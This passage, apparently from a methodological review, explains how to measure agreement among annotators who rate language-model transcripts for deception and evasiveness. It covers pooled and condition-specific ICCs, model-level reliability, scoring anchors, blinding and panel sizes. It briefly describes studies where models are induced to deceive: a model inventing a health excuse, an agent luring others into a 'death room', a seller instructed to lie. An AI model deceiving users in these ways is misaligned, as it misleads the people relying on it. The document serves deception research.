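In exams, official rubrics and trained raters supply the reference scores. For evasiveness in model transcripts, a reference panel has to set the standard by convention, so a calibrated score of 6 means only that the panel would probably have given the transcript a 6. Such scores are enough to compare studies that use the same anchors.

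## What does one pooled figure over features, models or conditions hide?

Every coefficient so far has described one feature scored on one set of transcripts. Most studies have several features and at least two experimental conditions, and many compare several language models. Researchers may then combine the scores and report a pooled coefficient, which is one reliability figure for several features, conditions or models.

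An intraclass correlation counts every stable difference between transcripts as real variance, including any difference between group averages. If a share p of the transcripts belongs to one of two groups and the group means are d points apart, pooling adds p(1 − p)d² to that variance. The pooled coefficient can therefore be high even if the annotators can't tell apart any two transcripts within a group.

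### Several features in one table

Suppose annotators score every transcript for flat denial and for hedging. Every transcript has a true score of 1 for denial and 4 for hedging, and each rating contains random noise with a variance of 1 (ignoring the ends of the scale). The transcripts don't differ on either feature, so the ICC for each is 0.

If the researchers stack the two sets of scores, each transcript takes up two rows, one with a true score of 4 for hedging and one with a true score of 1 for denial. The variance between rows is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 2.25. With an error variance of 1 for a single rating, the ICC is 2.25/(2.25 + 1) = 0.69. For the mean of four annotators it rises to 2.25/2.5 = 0.90, even though the annotators have shown only that they find more hedging than denial.

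Chance-corrected coefficients have the same problem. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the steps of AI agents' work with ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, retrieving information and executing commands. They then compared the model's labels with one person's on 56 steps. Cohen's kappa over all 560 decisions was 0.30. Separate kappas for the nine labels that occurred ranged from −0.16 to 0.43, and only the one for retrieval was above 0.30.

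Much of the pooled kappa comes from the labels' different frequencies. The human annotator marked 41 steps as executing and six as reflection, and the model's labels were similarly uneven. If both had assigned labels at random with the same frequencies, their expected kappa would be 0 for every label, but their pooled kappa would be about 0.18. Readers can calculate this only because Zhao and colleagues printed the separate figures.

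Pooling can also hide one reliable feature among several unreliable ones. Suppose five features have the same mean score and a noise variance of 1. The variance between transcripts is 4 for one feature and 0.25 for each of the others, so the ICC is 0.80 for the first and 0.20 for the rest. The pooled ICC is 0.50, which understates the reliability of the first feature and overstates that of the other four.

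Even a coefficient for a single feature describes only the group of annotators it was computed from. In *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021), raters in three cities labelled emotions in the same samples, using the same platform and annotation templates. Their reliability was about the same in every city for love but varied a lot for contemplation, so the variation must have come from the raters. A bootstrap interval from one city would not have captured it, because the bootstrap resamples only that group's ratings.

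Some studies need one agreement figure for several features because they add the features up into a single deception index. The researchers should then compute the index for each annotator and transcript and calculate the ICC on those values. The table for this ICC has only one row per transcript, so the features' different average levels can't inflate the result.

### Honest and deceptive transcripts together

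Suppose half the transcripts are honest and half deceptive, the deceptive ones are two points more evasive, and transcripts within each condition are equally evasive. With a noise variance of 1, the variance between transcripts is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1, so the pooled ICC is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, even though the ICC within each condition is 0.

The pooled figure is useful here if the researchers want to separate deceptive transcripts from honest ones, because the two-point gap between them is real. Assuming normal noise, a single annotator would score a randomly chosen deceptive transcript above a randomly chosen honest one about 92% of the time. But the annotator would do no better than chance at ordering two transcripts from the same condition. The pooled figure is therefore no use for finding the worst cases among the deceptive transcripts, or for testing whether a stronger instruction to deceive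 produces more evasion.

Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec (2022), in *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models*, base the choice between the two figures on whether the person who makes the final judgement takes the group into account. Their example is teacher hiring, where officials probably consider what kind of referee wrote a reference when they interpret its ratings. A reliability estimate for that use should remove the average differences between kinds of referee. If the decision rests on the ratings alone, the estimate should include them.

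An auditor who sorts transcripts by score without knowing which runs were deceptive needs the pooled figure, while a researcher who grades transcripts within a known condition needs the within-condition figure.

The pooled figure also depends on the share of transcripts that are deceptive. If only 10% were deceptive, the variance between transcripts in the example would fall to 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36 and the pooled ICC to 0.26. At 1%, the ICC would be 0.04. The annotators and the two-point gap are the same in all three cases. An auditor who expects deception to be rare shouldn't use the coefficient from a study that induced it in half the runs.

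Splitting a study by condition can also lower the ICC because transcripts within a condition tend to be more alike. This similarity is one of the three causes of a low coefficient listed in the previous section. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a software demonstration of the effect using reviews of grant proposals. When the demonstration includes only proposals from a narrow range of quality, the estimated reliability is often zero, even though reliability over all the proposals may be sufficient.

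Reliability can also differ between conditions, either because the transcripts vary more in one condition or because annotators agree less in one. Better instructions may reduce disagreement between annotators but can't increase the variation between transcripts. Martinková and colleagues model both causes by letting the variance between rated items and the residual variance depend on the group. The more common approach is to estimate reliability separately in each group, but they cite an earlier study in which a model with group-specific variances found a difference that separate estimates had missed.

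### From single transcripts to model averages

Researchers who compare language models often average the scores of many transcripts from each model. These averages can be much more reliable than a single transcript's score. Researchers can explain the difference with generalizability theory, which extends the analysis of variance behind the ICC to studies with more than two sources of variation. They first name the object of measurement, which is whatever they want to compare. They then treat everything they might have chosen differently, such as the annotators or the prompts, as a possible source of error, called a facet.

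The same thing can be an object of measurement in one study and a facet in another. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the objects are people taking a writing test, and tasks and raters are random facets because the conclusions should hold beyond the particular ones in the study. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models are part of the measuring instrument, so models and prompts are both facets to average over. In a study that compares models, the model is the object and its transcripts are a source of error.

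A transcript is one of many that the model could have produced. If the sampled transcripts happen to be more evasive than the model usually is, adding annotators will measure those transcripts more precisely but won't correct the model's average. That average also depends on which prompts the researchers wrote, because a model may dodge questions about product faults but answer questions about its own instructions directly.

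Suppose every model answers the same n prompts, r times each, and k annotators score each transcript, with different annotators for different transcripts. The variance of the observed model means is then

σₘ² + σₘₚ²/n + σₜ²/(nr) + σₑ²/(nrk)

- σₘ² is the variance of the models' true averages over all the prompts that could have been used.
- σₘₚ² comes from models reacting differently to particular prompts.
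- σₜ² now means the variance between transcripts that one model produces for the same prompt.
- σₑ² is the variance between annotators' scores for the same transcript, including their offsets.

The reliability of a model mean is σₘ² divided by the whole sum. For clustered data, *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021) calls the equivalent reliability of a cluster's mean "level 2 reliability".

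Suppose the four variances are 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.0, and that no prompt raises or lowers all the models' scores together. One annotator's score has a reliability of (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4.0 = 0.25 as a measure of the transcript, but only 0.3/4.0 = 0.08 as a measure of the model. With 40 ratings per model, the reliability of the model mean depends on how the researchers spread them:

| Prompts | Transcripts per prompt | Annotators per transcript | Reliability of a model mean |
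|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.28 |

With a single prompt, the reliability could not exceed 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.50, however many transcripts and annotators the researchers added. The best allocation for a real study depends on its variances and costs, which a later section covers.

The formula needs extra terms for other designs. If different models answer different prompts, a prompt that invites evasion from every model raises the scores of only the models that received it, so its general effect also becomes error. If the same few annotators score everything, each annotator's overall harshness or leniency cancels when researchers compare models, but a tendency to score one model's style harshly doesn't. That error shrinks with more annotators but not with more transcripts.

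### Ratings of 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a rare set of human ratings with coefficients for both single responses and model averages. The study tested whether models' questionnaire answers about themselves match their behaviour. Contreras ran 20 everyday prompts five times each on 25 models from 17 developers, producing 2,500 responses. On the crowdsourcing site Prolific, 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of these responses. Each person read six, plus one response used to monitor accuracy, and rated five features on a five-point scale.

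The last column of the table converts the model-level reliability into the chance of putting two random models in the right order, using Baker's formula from the previous section:

| Feature | What raters judged | ICC for single responses | Reliability of model averages | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Holding back from the request | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Boldness | Taking an original approach | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
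| Responsiveness | Addressing the user's situation | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Verbosity | Giving more than the user asked for | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Deference | Withholding its own judgement | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Contreras labels the coefficients for single responses ICC(2,k), so they describe the reliability of several raters' mean score. Each response had about three ratings on average. If k is three, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability between 0.07 and 0.20 for one person's rating. The label is also slightly imprecise, because ICC(2,k) assumes that every rater scored every response.

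Contreras argues that averaging over prompts and raters removes much of the noise in single responses. Reliability for responsiveness does rise, from 0.18 for single responses to 0.47 for model averages, but for verbosity it falls from 0.42 to 0.31. This may be because averaging also changes which differences count as real. Differences between single responses count whether they come from the model or the prompt, but for model averages only differences between models count. Verbosity may depend mostly on the prompt, since "when did the roman empire fall?" leaves more room for unrequested detail than a request for a fairy tale. The drop could also be chance, because 25 models are too few to estimate these reliabilities precisely.

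### Do the ratings support a ranking?

The human ratings don't support a full ranking of the 25 models. By Baker's formula, they would put about 63 of the 300 pairs of models in the wrong order for guardedness, and about 94 for verbosity or deference. Contreras states that the paper's conclusions are not about the ranking of particular models.

The ratings can still separate some models at the extremes. On guardedness, Amazon's Nova 2 Pro scored 2.25 standard deviations above the average model (standard error 0.52) and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 1.51 below it (standard error 0.31), so that order is probably right. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.92 above the average (standard error 0.57), which is too close to Nova 2 Pro's score to rank the two.

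A single reliability figure for all 25 models hides differences in how many ratings each model received and which prompts it answered. GPT-5.4's average is less precise than Nova 2 Pro's because it comes from only 17 ratings of seven responses, compared with 57 ratings of 19. None of Claude Haiku 4.5's rated responses answered the prompts that Contreras wrote to bring out responsiveness or boldness, so comparing its score with another model's is partly a comparison of prompts.

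### Halves that share transcripts

The model-level reliabilities are probably too high as estimates of how well the ratings measure the models in general. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings at random into two halves, correlated the halves' averages across the 25 models and applied the Spearman–Brown correction. Because this splits ratings instead of responses, a response with three ratings has about a three in four chance of contributing to both halves. An unusually guarded response can then raise both averages, which makes its guardedness look like a stable property of the model.

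The invented variances from the table of designs illustrate the size of this error. Suppose each model has twelve transcripts from different prompts, with three ratings each, which is close to the averages in Contreras's study. The true reliability of a model mean would be 0.68, but splitting the ratings into random halves would give an estimate of about 0.77. Contreras's standard errors have a similar weakness, because they come from resampling ratings and not whole responses.

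The paper also contains some indirect evidence that the choice of responses mattered. Three language models rated the responses as judges. Human and judge averages correlated at 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference when both covered the same 300 responses, but at 0.63 and 0.25 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500. The correlations for the other three features changed by 0.03 or less. This evidence is only suggestive, because Contreras had chosen the 300 responses to span a wide range of judge scores, which also tends to raise agreement.

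The human averages contain some information about the models, since they still correlate with the judges' averages over the full set. Contreras's main finding is fairly robust to an overestimate of the human averages' reliability. Models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings, or −0.18 after correction for unreliability. If the true reliability were 0.40 instead of 0.62, the corrected figure would still be only about −0.22. The same overestimate would distort a ranking of models much more.

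Zhao and colleagues used a stricter method for 318 features of agents' behaviour and language, which they calculated automatically from 27,803 runs of 80 models. They assigned each whole run to one half of the data, so no run could contribute to both halves. They also checked whether differences between models on one kind of task carried over to others, and used ICC(1) to estimate how much of the variation between runs came from the model.

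Of the 179 features that were stable within tasks, 61 failed the second check because they did not carry over sufficiently from one kind of task to another. One feature that passed, the share of an agent's behaviour spent retrieving information, had a split-half reliability of 0.94 within tasks, but an average correlation of 0.31 between tasks and an ICC(1) of 0.11. A study with only one kind of task could have reported the 0.94 without showing how little the difference between models generalised.

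These features involved no human raters, but the same procedure works for human scores. Researchers should put all the ratings of a transcript in the same half. If they want conclusions that apply beyond their own prompts, they should also keep all the transcripts from a prompt together. Every model should answer the same prompts, because no split of the data can show the effect of prompts a model never received.

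### Separate coefficients first

Researchers should report a coefficient for each feature within each condition, and include a pooled figure only alongside them. Suppose deceptive transcripts make up half the set and are on average two points more evasive than honest ones. The true scores have a variance of 1 among the deceptive transcripts and 0.25 among the honest ones, and the noise variance is 1 in both conditions. The ICC is then 0.50 within the deceptive condition, 0.20 within the honest condition and 0.62 for the two combined. With all three figures, readers can see that a single annotator's scores are more useful for telling the conditions apart than for grading honest transcripts.

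Splitting the data by condition makes each estimate less precise, since fifty transcripts become two groups of twenty-five. If the variances look similar in both conditions, researchers can fit one model to all the transcripts with a separate mean for each condition. This gives a single within-condition coefficient from the whole set, without counting the difference between the condition means as reliability. Because this coefficient is still a pooled figure, researchers should report it with the separate estimates and their intervals.

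## How reliably have people rated language-model transcripts, and what makes ratings better?

Two experts who label responses as deceptive or honest can agree closely, with a kappa above 0.8. Agreement on finer questions, such as which kind of deception occurred or how empathetic a reply is, varies much more. Part of that variation comes from the wording of the task and the choice of transcripts, both of which researchers can control.

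### Agreement about deception

*DECOR* is the largest of the deception studies. Its 600 scenarios put the model DeepSeek-R1 under pressure to mislead. In one, the model acts as a celebrity's publicist and is asked to make up a health excuse for the star's absences. Two researchers who specialise in deception by language models independently labelled the model's stated reasoning and its responses. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for the reasoning and 0.84 for the responses.

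The scenarios came from five domains, with 120 in each. Kappa for the responses was 0.93 in economy, 0.91 in healthcare, 0.88 in social interactions and 0.87 in entertainment, but only 0.55 in education. The paper attributes the low figure to how hard it is to tell strategic vagueness from teachers' simplifications. The published percentages imply that 26 of the 49 disagreements about responses came from education. Without that domain, kappa would be about 0.90.

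The material probably raised agreement scores in the other domains. A request to invent an excuse makes the purpose of the reply fairly obvious. Also, 47% of the responses were deceptive, which put chance agreement close to its minimum.

Agreement was lower when annotators had to name the kind of deception. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language-model agents chose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" where they lost points. Only one agent knew which room was the death room, and nobody told it to deceive the others. Three annotators sorted that agent's behaviour into eight categories, such as luring another agent into the death room, withholding the information and disclosing it. They classified 24 of the 392 runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. Merging the categories into honest, deceptive and mixed raised alpha to 0.76.

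A rule-based classifier also categorised every run. Each of the three annotators rated 24 runs, and they matched the classifier on 75%, 83% and 96% of them. The best and worst annotators were only five runs apart, so the gap may not reflect a large difference in skill. Casey and colleagues warn that the interval around their alpha is wide.

The kappa of 0.79 in *Lies We Can See* comes from a much more detailed task. Two of the game's main developers went through logs step by step and marked every deceptive act by an imposter, such as faking a task or accusing an innocent player. The final scheme has 23 kinds of act. The paper reports the kappa for 48 logs but also states that the second annotator's labels are available for only ten, so the figure probably covers only the 20 imposters in those ten logs.

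The kappa for each imposter pools the decisions about all 23 acts at every step. Some acts are much rarer than others, so pooling may have inflated the kappa, as it did for the behaviour labels that Zhao and colleagues studied.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 20 crowdworkers, instead of experts, rate 60 dialogues from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The dialogues came from four tasks, 15 from each, including one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The account of this human study gives no coefficient for agreement between the annotators, only correlations between their ratings and five automatic measures of deception. The highest correlation was 0.79, for a measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved away from the truth.

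That correlation gives a rough lower bound on the missing coefficient. Apart from chance, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so the human scores should have had a reliability of at least 0.79², or 0.62. If the correlation was computed over the 60 dialogues, its 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, and the lower end implies a minimum of only 0.45. Differences between the four tasks could also have inflated the correlation. If the scores were averages over several crowdworkers, one crowdworker's ratings would be less reliable than those averages.

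### Agreement about degrees

Agreement has varied from poor to good when people rate how much of a quality a text contains. The alphas for empathic communication ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, and Kanaan and colleagues' two annotators had an ICC(2,1) of 0.39 for trustworthiness. Single ratings by members of the public in Contreras's study appear to have been even less reliable.

The same experts rated every component of empathy, so their training can't explain why they agreed on one component but not another. Agreement between the two experts in *DECOR* also rose from 0.55 to 0.93 when only the subject of the conversations changed.

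### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| Study | What each judgement decided | Annotators | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DECOR* | Whether a response was deceptive | Two deception researchers | Kappa 0.84 |
| *Lies We Can See* | Whether each of 23 acts occurred at a step | Two developers of the game | Kappa 0.79 |
| Casey and colleagues | Which of eight behaviours a run showed | Three annotators | Alpha 0.71 |
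| Study of empathic communication | How strongly a conversation showed one component of empathy | Experts | Alpha 0.29 to 0.78 |
| Kanaan and colleagues | How trustworthy a claim would seem, from 1 to 5 | Two people | ICC(2,1) 0.39 |

This table doesn't show that the annotators in *DECOR* were the best, because people have fewer ways to disagree when they choose between two labels than between eight. In the death-room study, alpha rose by 0.05 when the same judgements by three people were grouped into three labels instead of eight.

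The annotators also differed in what they knew. *Lies We Can See* used the game's developers because outsiders were unlikely to know the game well enough to recognise deceptive acts in raw logs. That is a sensible reason, but a laboratory that hires graduate students to apply the same scheme could get a quite different figure from the developers' 0.79.

The choice of transcripts affects agreement as much. Scenarios that push a model towards deception produce many clear cases of lying. The same annotators would probably have a lower agreement coefficient on ordinary conversations, in which a model distorts the truth only slightly and occasionally.

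Researchers can also raise agreement by removing hard cases, sometimes without meaning to. Letting annotators label a response "unclear" can be useful, but if a study drops every unclear response before computing agreement, the coefficient describes only the easier ones. Leaving out a single hard domain, education, would raise the kappa in *DECOR* from 0.84 to about 0.90.

Figures for agreement between people and a model don't belong in the same ranking either. The automated monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* matched human labels with an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive responses. F1 doesn't count the responses that both labelled honest, so it can't be read as a kappa. An F1 of 0.916 would correspond to a kappa of 0.83 if the monitor and the humans each labelled half the responses deceptive, but only 0.58 if each labelled 80% deceptive.

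### Experience with human statements

Psychologists have rated verbal features of people's statements for much longer than researchers have rated language-model transcripts. Criteria-based content analysis is a method for assessing whether a witness, often a child in an abuse case, is describing a real experience. Trained raters judge a written statement on 19 criteria, such as how much detail it contains and whether the witness reproduces conversations.

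*Can Credibility Criteria Be Assessed Reliably?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of research on how well raters agree when they assess credibility criteria. Reliability was acceptable for most criteria on most statistics, but not on Cohen's kappa. The results varied widely, and for some criteria they depended on how intensively the raters had trained, which kind of rating scale they used and how often the criterion occurred.

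These comparisons are between studies, so they can't prove that training or a different scale would have changed any particular result, but they suggest that both are worth examining. Researchers who rate model transcripts can choose the training and the scale, and they can select transcripts in which the feature occurs often enough to test agreement.

### Wording that annotators can check

The education domain in *DECOR* is the clearest example of a wording problem. Annotators had to decide whether vague wording served to mask a problem, and in teaching the same sentence can be a cover-up or a considerate simplification. Agreement was above 0.9 in healthcare and economy, which contain more concrete claims, such as side effects and prices. The domains differ in other ways too, so these results don't isolate the effect of concreteness. They are consistent with the comparison of question-answering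 systems, in which judges agreed best on the criterion with the most concrete definition.

One scenario in *DECOR* shows how to reword a question so that annotators can answer it from the text. A model has to promote a college that has low enrolment and no partnerships with elite institutions. Researchers can ask whether the reply states that the college has no such partnerships, instead of asking whether it is deliberately vague, which invites annotators to guess at its purpose.

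Casey and colleagues took this approach furthest, though they used language models as the labellers. For each message, three models recorded details such as which rooms it named, who it assigned to which room and whether it called a room safe. The models had no information about which room was the death room. A message sending another agent there reads just like a harmless one, so suspicion about an agent could have little influence on the labels. A program then compared the labels with the game record and worked out the category. It reached the same final category from all three models' labels in 346 of the 392 runs. Human annotators could work in the same way, without having to judge whether an agent was lying.

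Narrow wording can cause annotators to miss problems. If they only check whether a reply contains the required fact, they will miss that it is buried in jargon. They can catch this by also rating a second feature, such as whether a customer could find the fact without specialist knowledge.

Annotators who look for omissions also need a list of what the model knew. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a conversation in which a nutritionist warns that giving up carbohydrates can temporarily reduce energy and suggests a balanced diet. They call the nutritionist moderately deceptive because, in the scenario, giving up carbohydrates boosts energy. A reader without that information would probably find the advice sound. Annotators who have the facts are therefore doing a different task from those who rely on common sense.

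### Scale points with examples

Abdulhai and colleagues described only the two ends of their scale, least and most deceptive, so each annotator had to decide what a 3 meant. Anchors settle this in advance by attaching a rule and an example passage to several points on the scale. In the imaginary study, suppose that a customer asks whether a heater has had any safety problems, and the model knows that the company recalled it in March because the cable can overheat. The guide for scoring the evasiveness of a reply could include:

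| Score | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the information the user asked for | "Yes, we recalled it in March because the cable can overheat." |
| 4 | Gives part of the information | "There was a recall in March." |
| 7 | Stays on the topic but leaves the information out | "We test every heater we sell." |
| 10 | Changes the subject | "It's our quietest heater, and it comes in three colours." |

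Annotators might reasonably disagree about whether the third reply is less evasive than the fourth, but with the anchors they don't have to decide this themselves. They use the scores between anchors for replies that fall between two examples.

The study by Plisiecki and colleagues provides indirect evidence for anchors. Even after practice, its three student raters largely agreed on which items contained more beliefs, but apparently not on what should be rated 1.

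Anchors should mainly reduce this kind of disagreement about levels. A research team can test this in a pilot by computing ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, and ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, with and without the anchors. If the anchors work as intended, ICC(2,1) will rise towards ICC(3,1). If both stay low, the annotators probably have different ideas of evasiveness, and the rules need more work than the examples.

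### One feature at a time

An annotator who has given a transcript a high score for evasiveness is likely to judge its hedging more harshly too. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It can make two features look related when only the annotator's general impression connects them. It can also raise agreement between annotators on both features if the transcript makes the same bad impression on everyone.

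The safest procedure is to score one feature for a whole batch of transcripts, then go through the batch again in a new order for the next feature. Rereading the batch for each feature may take too much time if the transcripts are long. A faster alternative is to score two or three features per reading and vary the question order between annotators.

An automated auditor provides some evidence that separate judgements help. *DECOR* has a language model split the background information into single facts and score how the response treats each one. The chance that a deceptive response scored above an honest one was 0.910 with every fact weighted equally, and 0.891 when the model scored the background information as a whole. This is a small gain for one model, and it concerns accuracy rather than agreement between people. The paper explains that single facts keep the auditor from relying on an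 overall impression, and human readers form such impressions too.

### Whole transcripts and single turns

Abdulhai and colleagues also describe a charity worker who answers a donor's questions over several turns. None of the replies contains an outright lie, and an automated judge that checked them one at a time found no deception. But by the end, the donor wrongly believes that the charity has already helped 100 children. Annotators who score single turns could easily miss an omission like this, because the missing information didn't belong to any particular turn.

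Annotators who rate a whole transcript must also decide how to combine its turns. Suppose a conversation has ten replies, nine of which deserve a 1 for evasiveness and one a 10. The average is 1.9 and the maximum is 10. Two annotators could agree about every reply and still give the conversation very different scores, because one rates its general tone and the other its worst moment. For conversations with several turns, the automated auditor in *DECOR* uses the maximum. That suits a search for any sign of deception, but it makes long conversations look worse, since they have more chances to contain one bad reply.

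The scoring guide therefore has to specify the unit, how to combine units and how to rate behaviour that changes. Casey and colleagues traced most of the disagreement between their annotators to two such points. One was whether the informed agent had started a plan that put another agent in the death room or had only gone along with it. The other was how to classify an agent that first acted deceptively and later gave a warning. The guide had a rule to call such a run mixed, but annotators still disagreed.

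The guide also has to specify which text counts. The game limited the length of messages, so agents sometimes wrote more than the others received. Classifying the text the agent wrote instead of the text the others received changed the category in 13 of the 392 runs. In ten of those runs, the agent had assigned another agent to the death room in a part of the message that the others never received.

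Ratings can also depend on whether annotators judge a model's response, its stated reasoning, or both together. In *DECOR*, the experts found deception in 43% of the responses about education but in 23% of the accompanying reasoning. Casey and colleagues excluded their agents' private notes.

### Hiding the model and the condition

Removing the label "induced" from a file is rarely enough to blind an annotator, because the transcript may include the instructions to the model. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, instructed the seller to lie to the buyer in some of the dialogues they generated. In the version annotators see, researchers should replace such instructions with the list of relevant facts. They need to write the list in the same way for both conditions so that annotators can't infer the condition from it.

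Knowing the outcome can also bias an annotator's rating of a transcript. After one round of the death-room game, an agent told another "tough luck on the draw". An annotator who reads that remark knows how the round ended and may find the earlier messages more sinister. The simplest solution is to end the transcript before the outcome.

Reading a model's reasoning can also influence how annotators rate its response. If the model writes in its reasoning that it will make up an excuse, an annotator who reads this first is unlikely to judge the response on its wording alone. To avoid this, different people can label the reasoning and the response, or the same people can label all the responses before they see any reasoning.

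Blinding matters most when annotators could guess the result the researchers hope for. In *Confidently Deceptive*, annotators chose which of two deceptive responses they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of the comparisons, they chose the one the model had said it could defend more firmly. The comparison was blinded. If annotators had seen the model's scores, they could have picked the response with the higher score, and the result would show little about how persuasive the text was.

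Experienced annotators may still recognise a model by the length and style of its responses. To check for this, researchers can ask annotators at the end to guess the model and condition of each transcript. If the guesses are much better than chance, the scores may partly reflect what the annotators expected of each model.

### Piloting, practice and discussion

The two annotators in *Lies We Can See* began without a shared codebook, so each read the logs and invented a scheme. The first annotator's scheme had 23 kinds of act and the second's had 28. The first recorded an average of 63 acts per match and the second 94. Twenty kinds of act matched one to one. The second annotator had divided the first's other three kinds more finely, so the authors merged those divisions. They also dropped the one kind that only the second annotator had used.

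This helps in writing a codebook because it reveals distinctions that one person would have missed, but it is a poor way to measure agreement. The kappa of 0.79 appears to come from the same logs that shaped the categories, and dropping a category that one annotator never used also removes a source of disagreement. It would be better to pilot the guide on some transcripts, finish revising it, and then compute the coefficient on transcripts that nobody used in the pilot. Casey and colleagues suggest using a fresh sample for their own study to see whether the same two rules cause problems again.

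Annotators need to practise after reading the guide and before scoring the real transcripts, since people who had the rule for mixed runs in writing still applied it differently. In a useful practice round, annotators score several transcripts alone, compare their scores with a reference score and its explanation, and then try new transcripts. Most of the practice time should go to borderline cases, which in a study of education would include both honest and misleading simplifications.

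Once the study begins, annotators should finish and save their scores before discussing them. The experts in *DECOR* labelled everything independently, then settled their 86 disagreements about reasoning and responses together to give each item a final label. The kappa measures agreement between their independent labels. Measuring the reliability of the final labels would require a second pair of experts to go through the whole procedure.

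When annotators discuss a disagreement, the final label may also just be the senior annotator's. Casey and colleagues limited this risk in cases where their three model judges each chose a different category. A person decided those cases but had to record the reason and the rule behind it, and could not overrule a majority. The researchers kept the original votes, so others can recompute the results without the human decisions.

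### Agreement without better measurement

A research team could quickly raise the kappa for education transcripts by telling annotators to count every simplification as deceptive, but the annotators would then label a lot of honest teaching as deception. Telling them never to count simplification would raise kappa just as well, but they would miss the cases where it misleads.

Surface markers cause a less obvious version of this problem. If the guide defines hedging as the number of times a reply uses "may", "might" or "could", two annotators will agree almost perfectly. But "the cable may overheat" is a plain and accurate warning, and "our engineers are looking at a range of factors" hedges without any of those words. Counting the words makes the scores more reliable but a worse measure of hedging.

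Training can also teach everyone the same bias. If the person who runs the practice rounds is lenient, the annotators will learn to be lenient. Their offsets from one another shrink, which raises ICC(2,1), but the panel as a whole moves away from how other people would score. The coefficient then generalises only to annotators with the same trainer, who may be few.

Researchers can look for these problems by giving the guide to people who had no part in writing it. *Lies We Can See* did something close to this with a doctoral student who had never worked on the game. The student read five logs without seeing the codebook and came up with 16 categories. Of the codebook's 23 kinds of act, eight matched one of these categories exactly, seven were part of broader categories, four overlapped partly and four had no match. Those four were rare, and two never occurred in the five games.

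The result suggests that many of the distinctions are visible to an outsider and that others depend on how finely the developers divided the categories. It doesn't show how well an outsider would agree with the developers when using their codebook. To test that, an outsider would have to score new transcripts with only the codebook as a guide. If the outsider agrees with the trained annotators much less than they agree with each other, their agreement depends partly on something that isn't in the codebook.

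## How many annotators and transcripts are needed, and who should rate what?

Researchers with a finished scoring guide can run a pilot and use its variance components to decide how many people should score each transcript. The components of the Shrout and Fleiss ratings (2.56 for transcripts, 5.24 for annotator offsets and 1.02 for residual disagreement) show how much this number depends on how the scores will be used.

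### From a pilot to a panel size

Suppose the researchers want panel means with a reliability of 0.80. For a reliability of R, the error variance can be at most σₜ²(1 − R)/R, which here is 2.56 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.64. If score levels matter, one annotator's score has an error variance of 5.24 + 1.02 = 6.26, and the mean of m annotators has an error variance of 6.26/m. This equals 0.64 when m is about 9.8, so the panel needs ten annotators. If only the order matters and the same people score every transcript, the error variance is 1.02/m, and two annotators are enough.

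| Target reliability of the panel mean | Annotators for absolute agreement | Annotators for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 23 | 4 |

For score levels, ten Hove and colleagues suggest that the standard error of measurement may be more informative than a reliability coefficient. With ten annotators, it is √0.626, or about 0.8 points. They also point out that the absolute-agreement coefficient describes a cut-off at the average score, which is the worst case. For a cut-off further away, generalizability theory adds the squared distance between the cut-off and the average to the transcript variance. The average here is 5.3, so a cut-off of 8 adds about 7.3, and three annotators are enough for a coefficient of 0.80. This only means that most transcripts are far from the cut-off. Three annotators still have a standard error of 1.4 points, so they will often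 misclassify transcripts close to 8.

### More transcripts or more annotators

These panel sizes depend on variance estimates, which are imprecise with only six transcripts. An approximate 95% interval for the standard deviation of the transcripts' true scores runs from 0.9 to 4.1 points. With 54 transcripts and the same mean squares, it would run from 1.3 to 2.0. More transcripts also improve the estimate of residual disagreement, so they narrow the interval for consistency.

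The extra transcripts have to resemble those in the main study. *Studies on Reliability and Measurement Error of Measurements in Medicine* (2023) warns against adding healthy people to a reliability study of an instrument for patients, because this makes the sample unrealistically varied. Adding a few extremely evasive transcripts to a pilot would also make the sample too varied, which would raise the ICC.

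Four annotators provide only four offsets, no matter how many transcripts they score. The next table shows how much uncertainty this would leave even if the researchers had enough transcripts to know every other quantity exactly.

| Annotators in the pilot | 95% interval for the standard deviation of offsets | 95% interval for ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 to 8.5 points | 0.03 to 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 4.2 points | 0.12 to 0.42 |
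| 30 | 1.8 to 3.1 points | 0.20 to 0.37 |

A team that plans to use score levels should therefore recruit more annotators for its pilot, even if each of them reads fewer transcripts.

### Intervals for the ICC and for alpha

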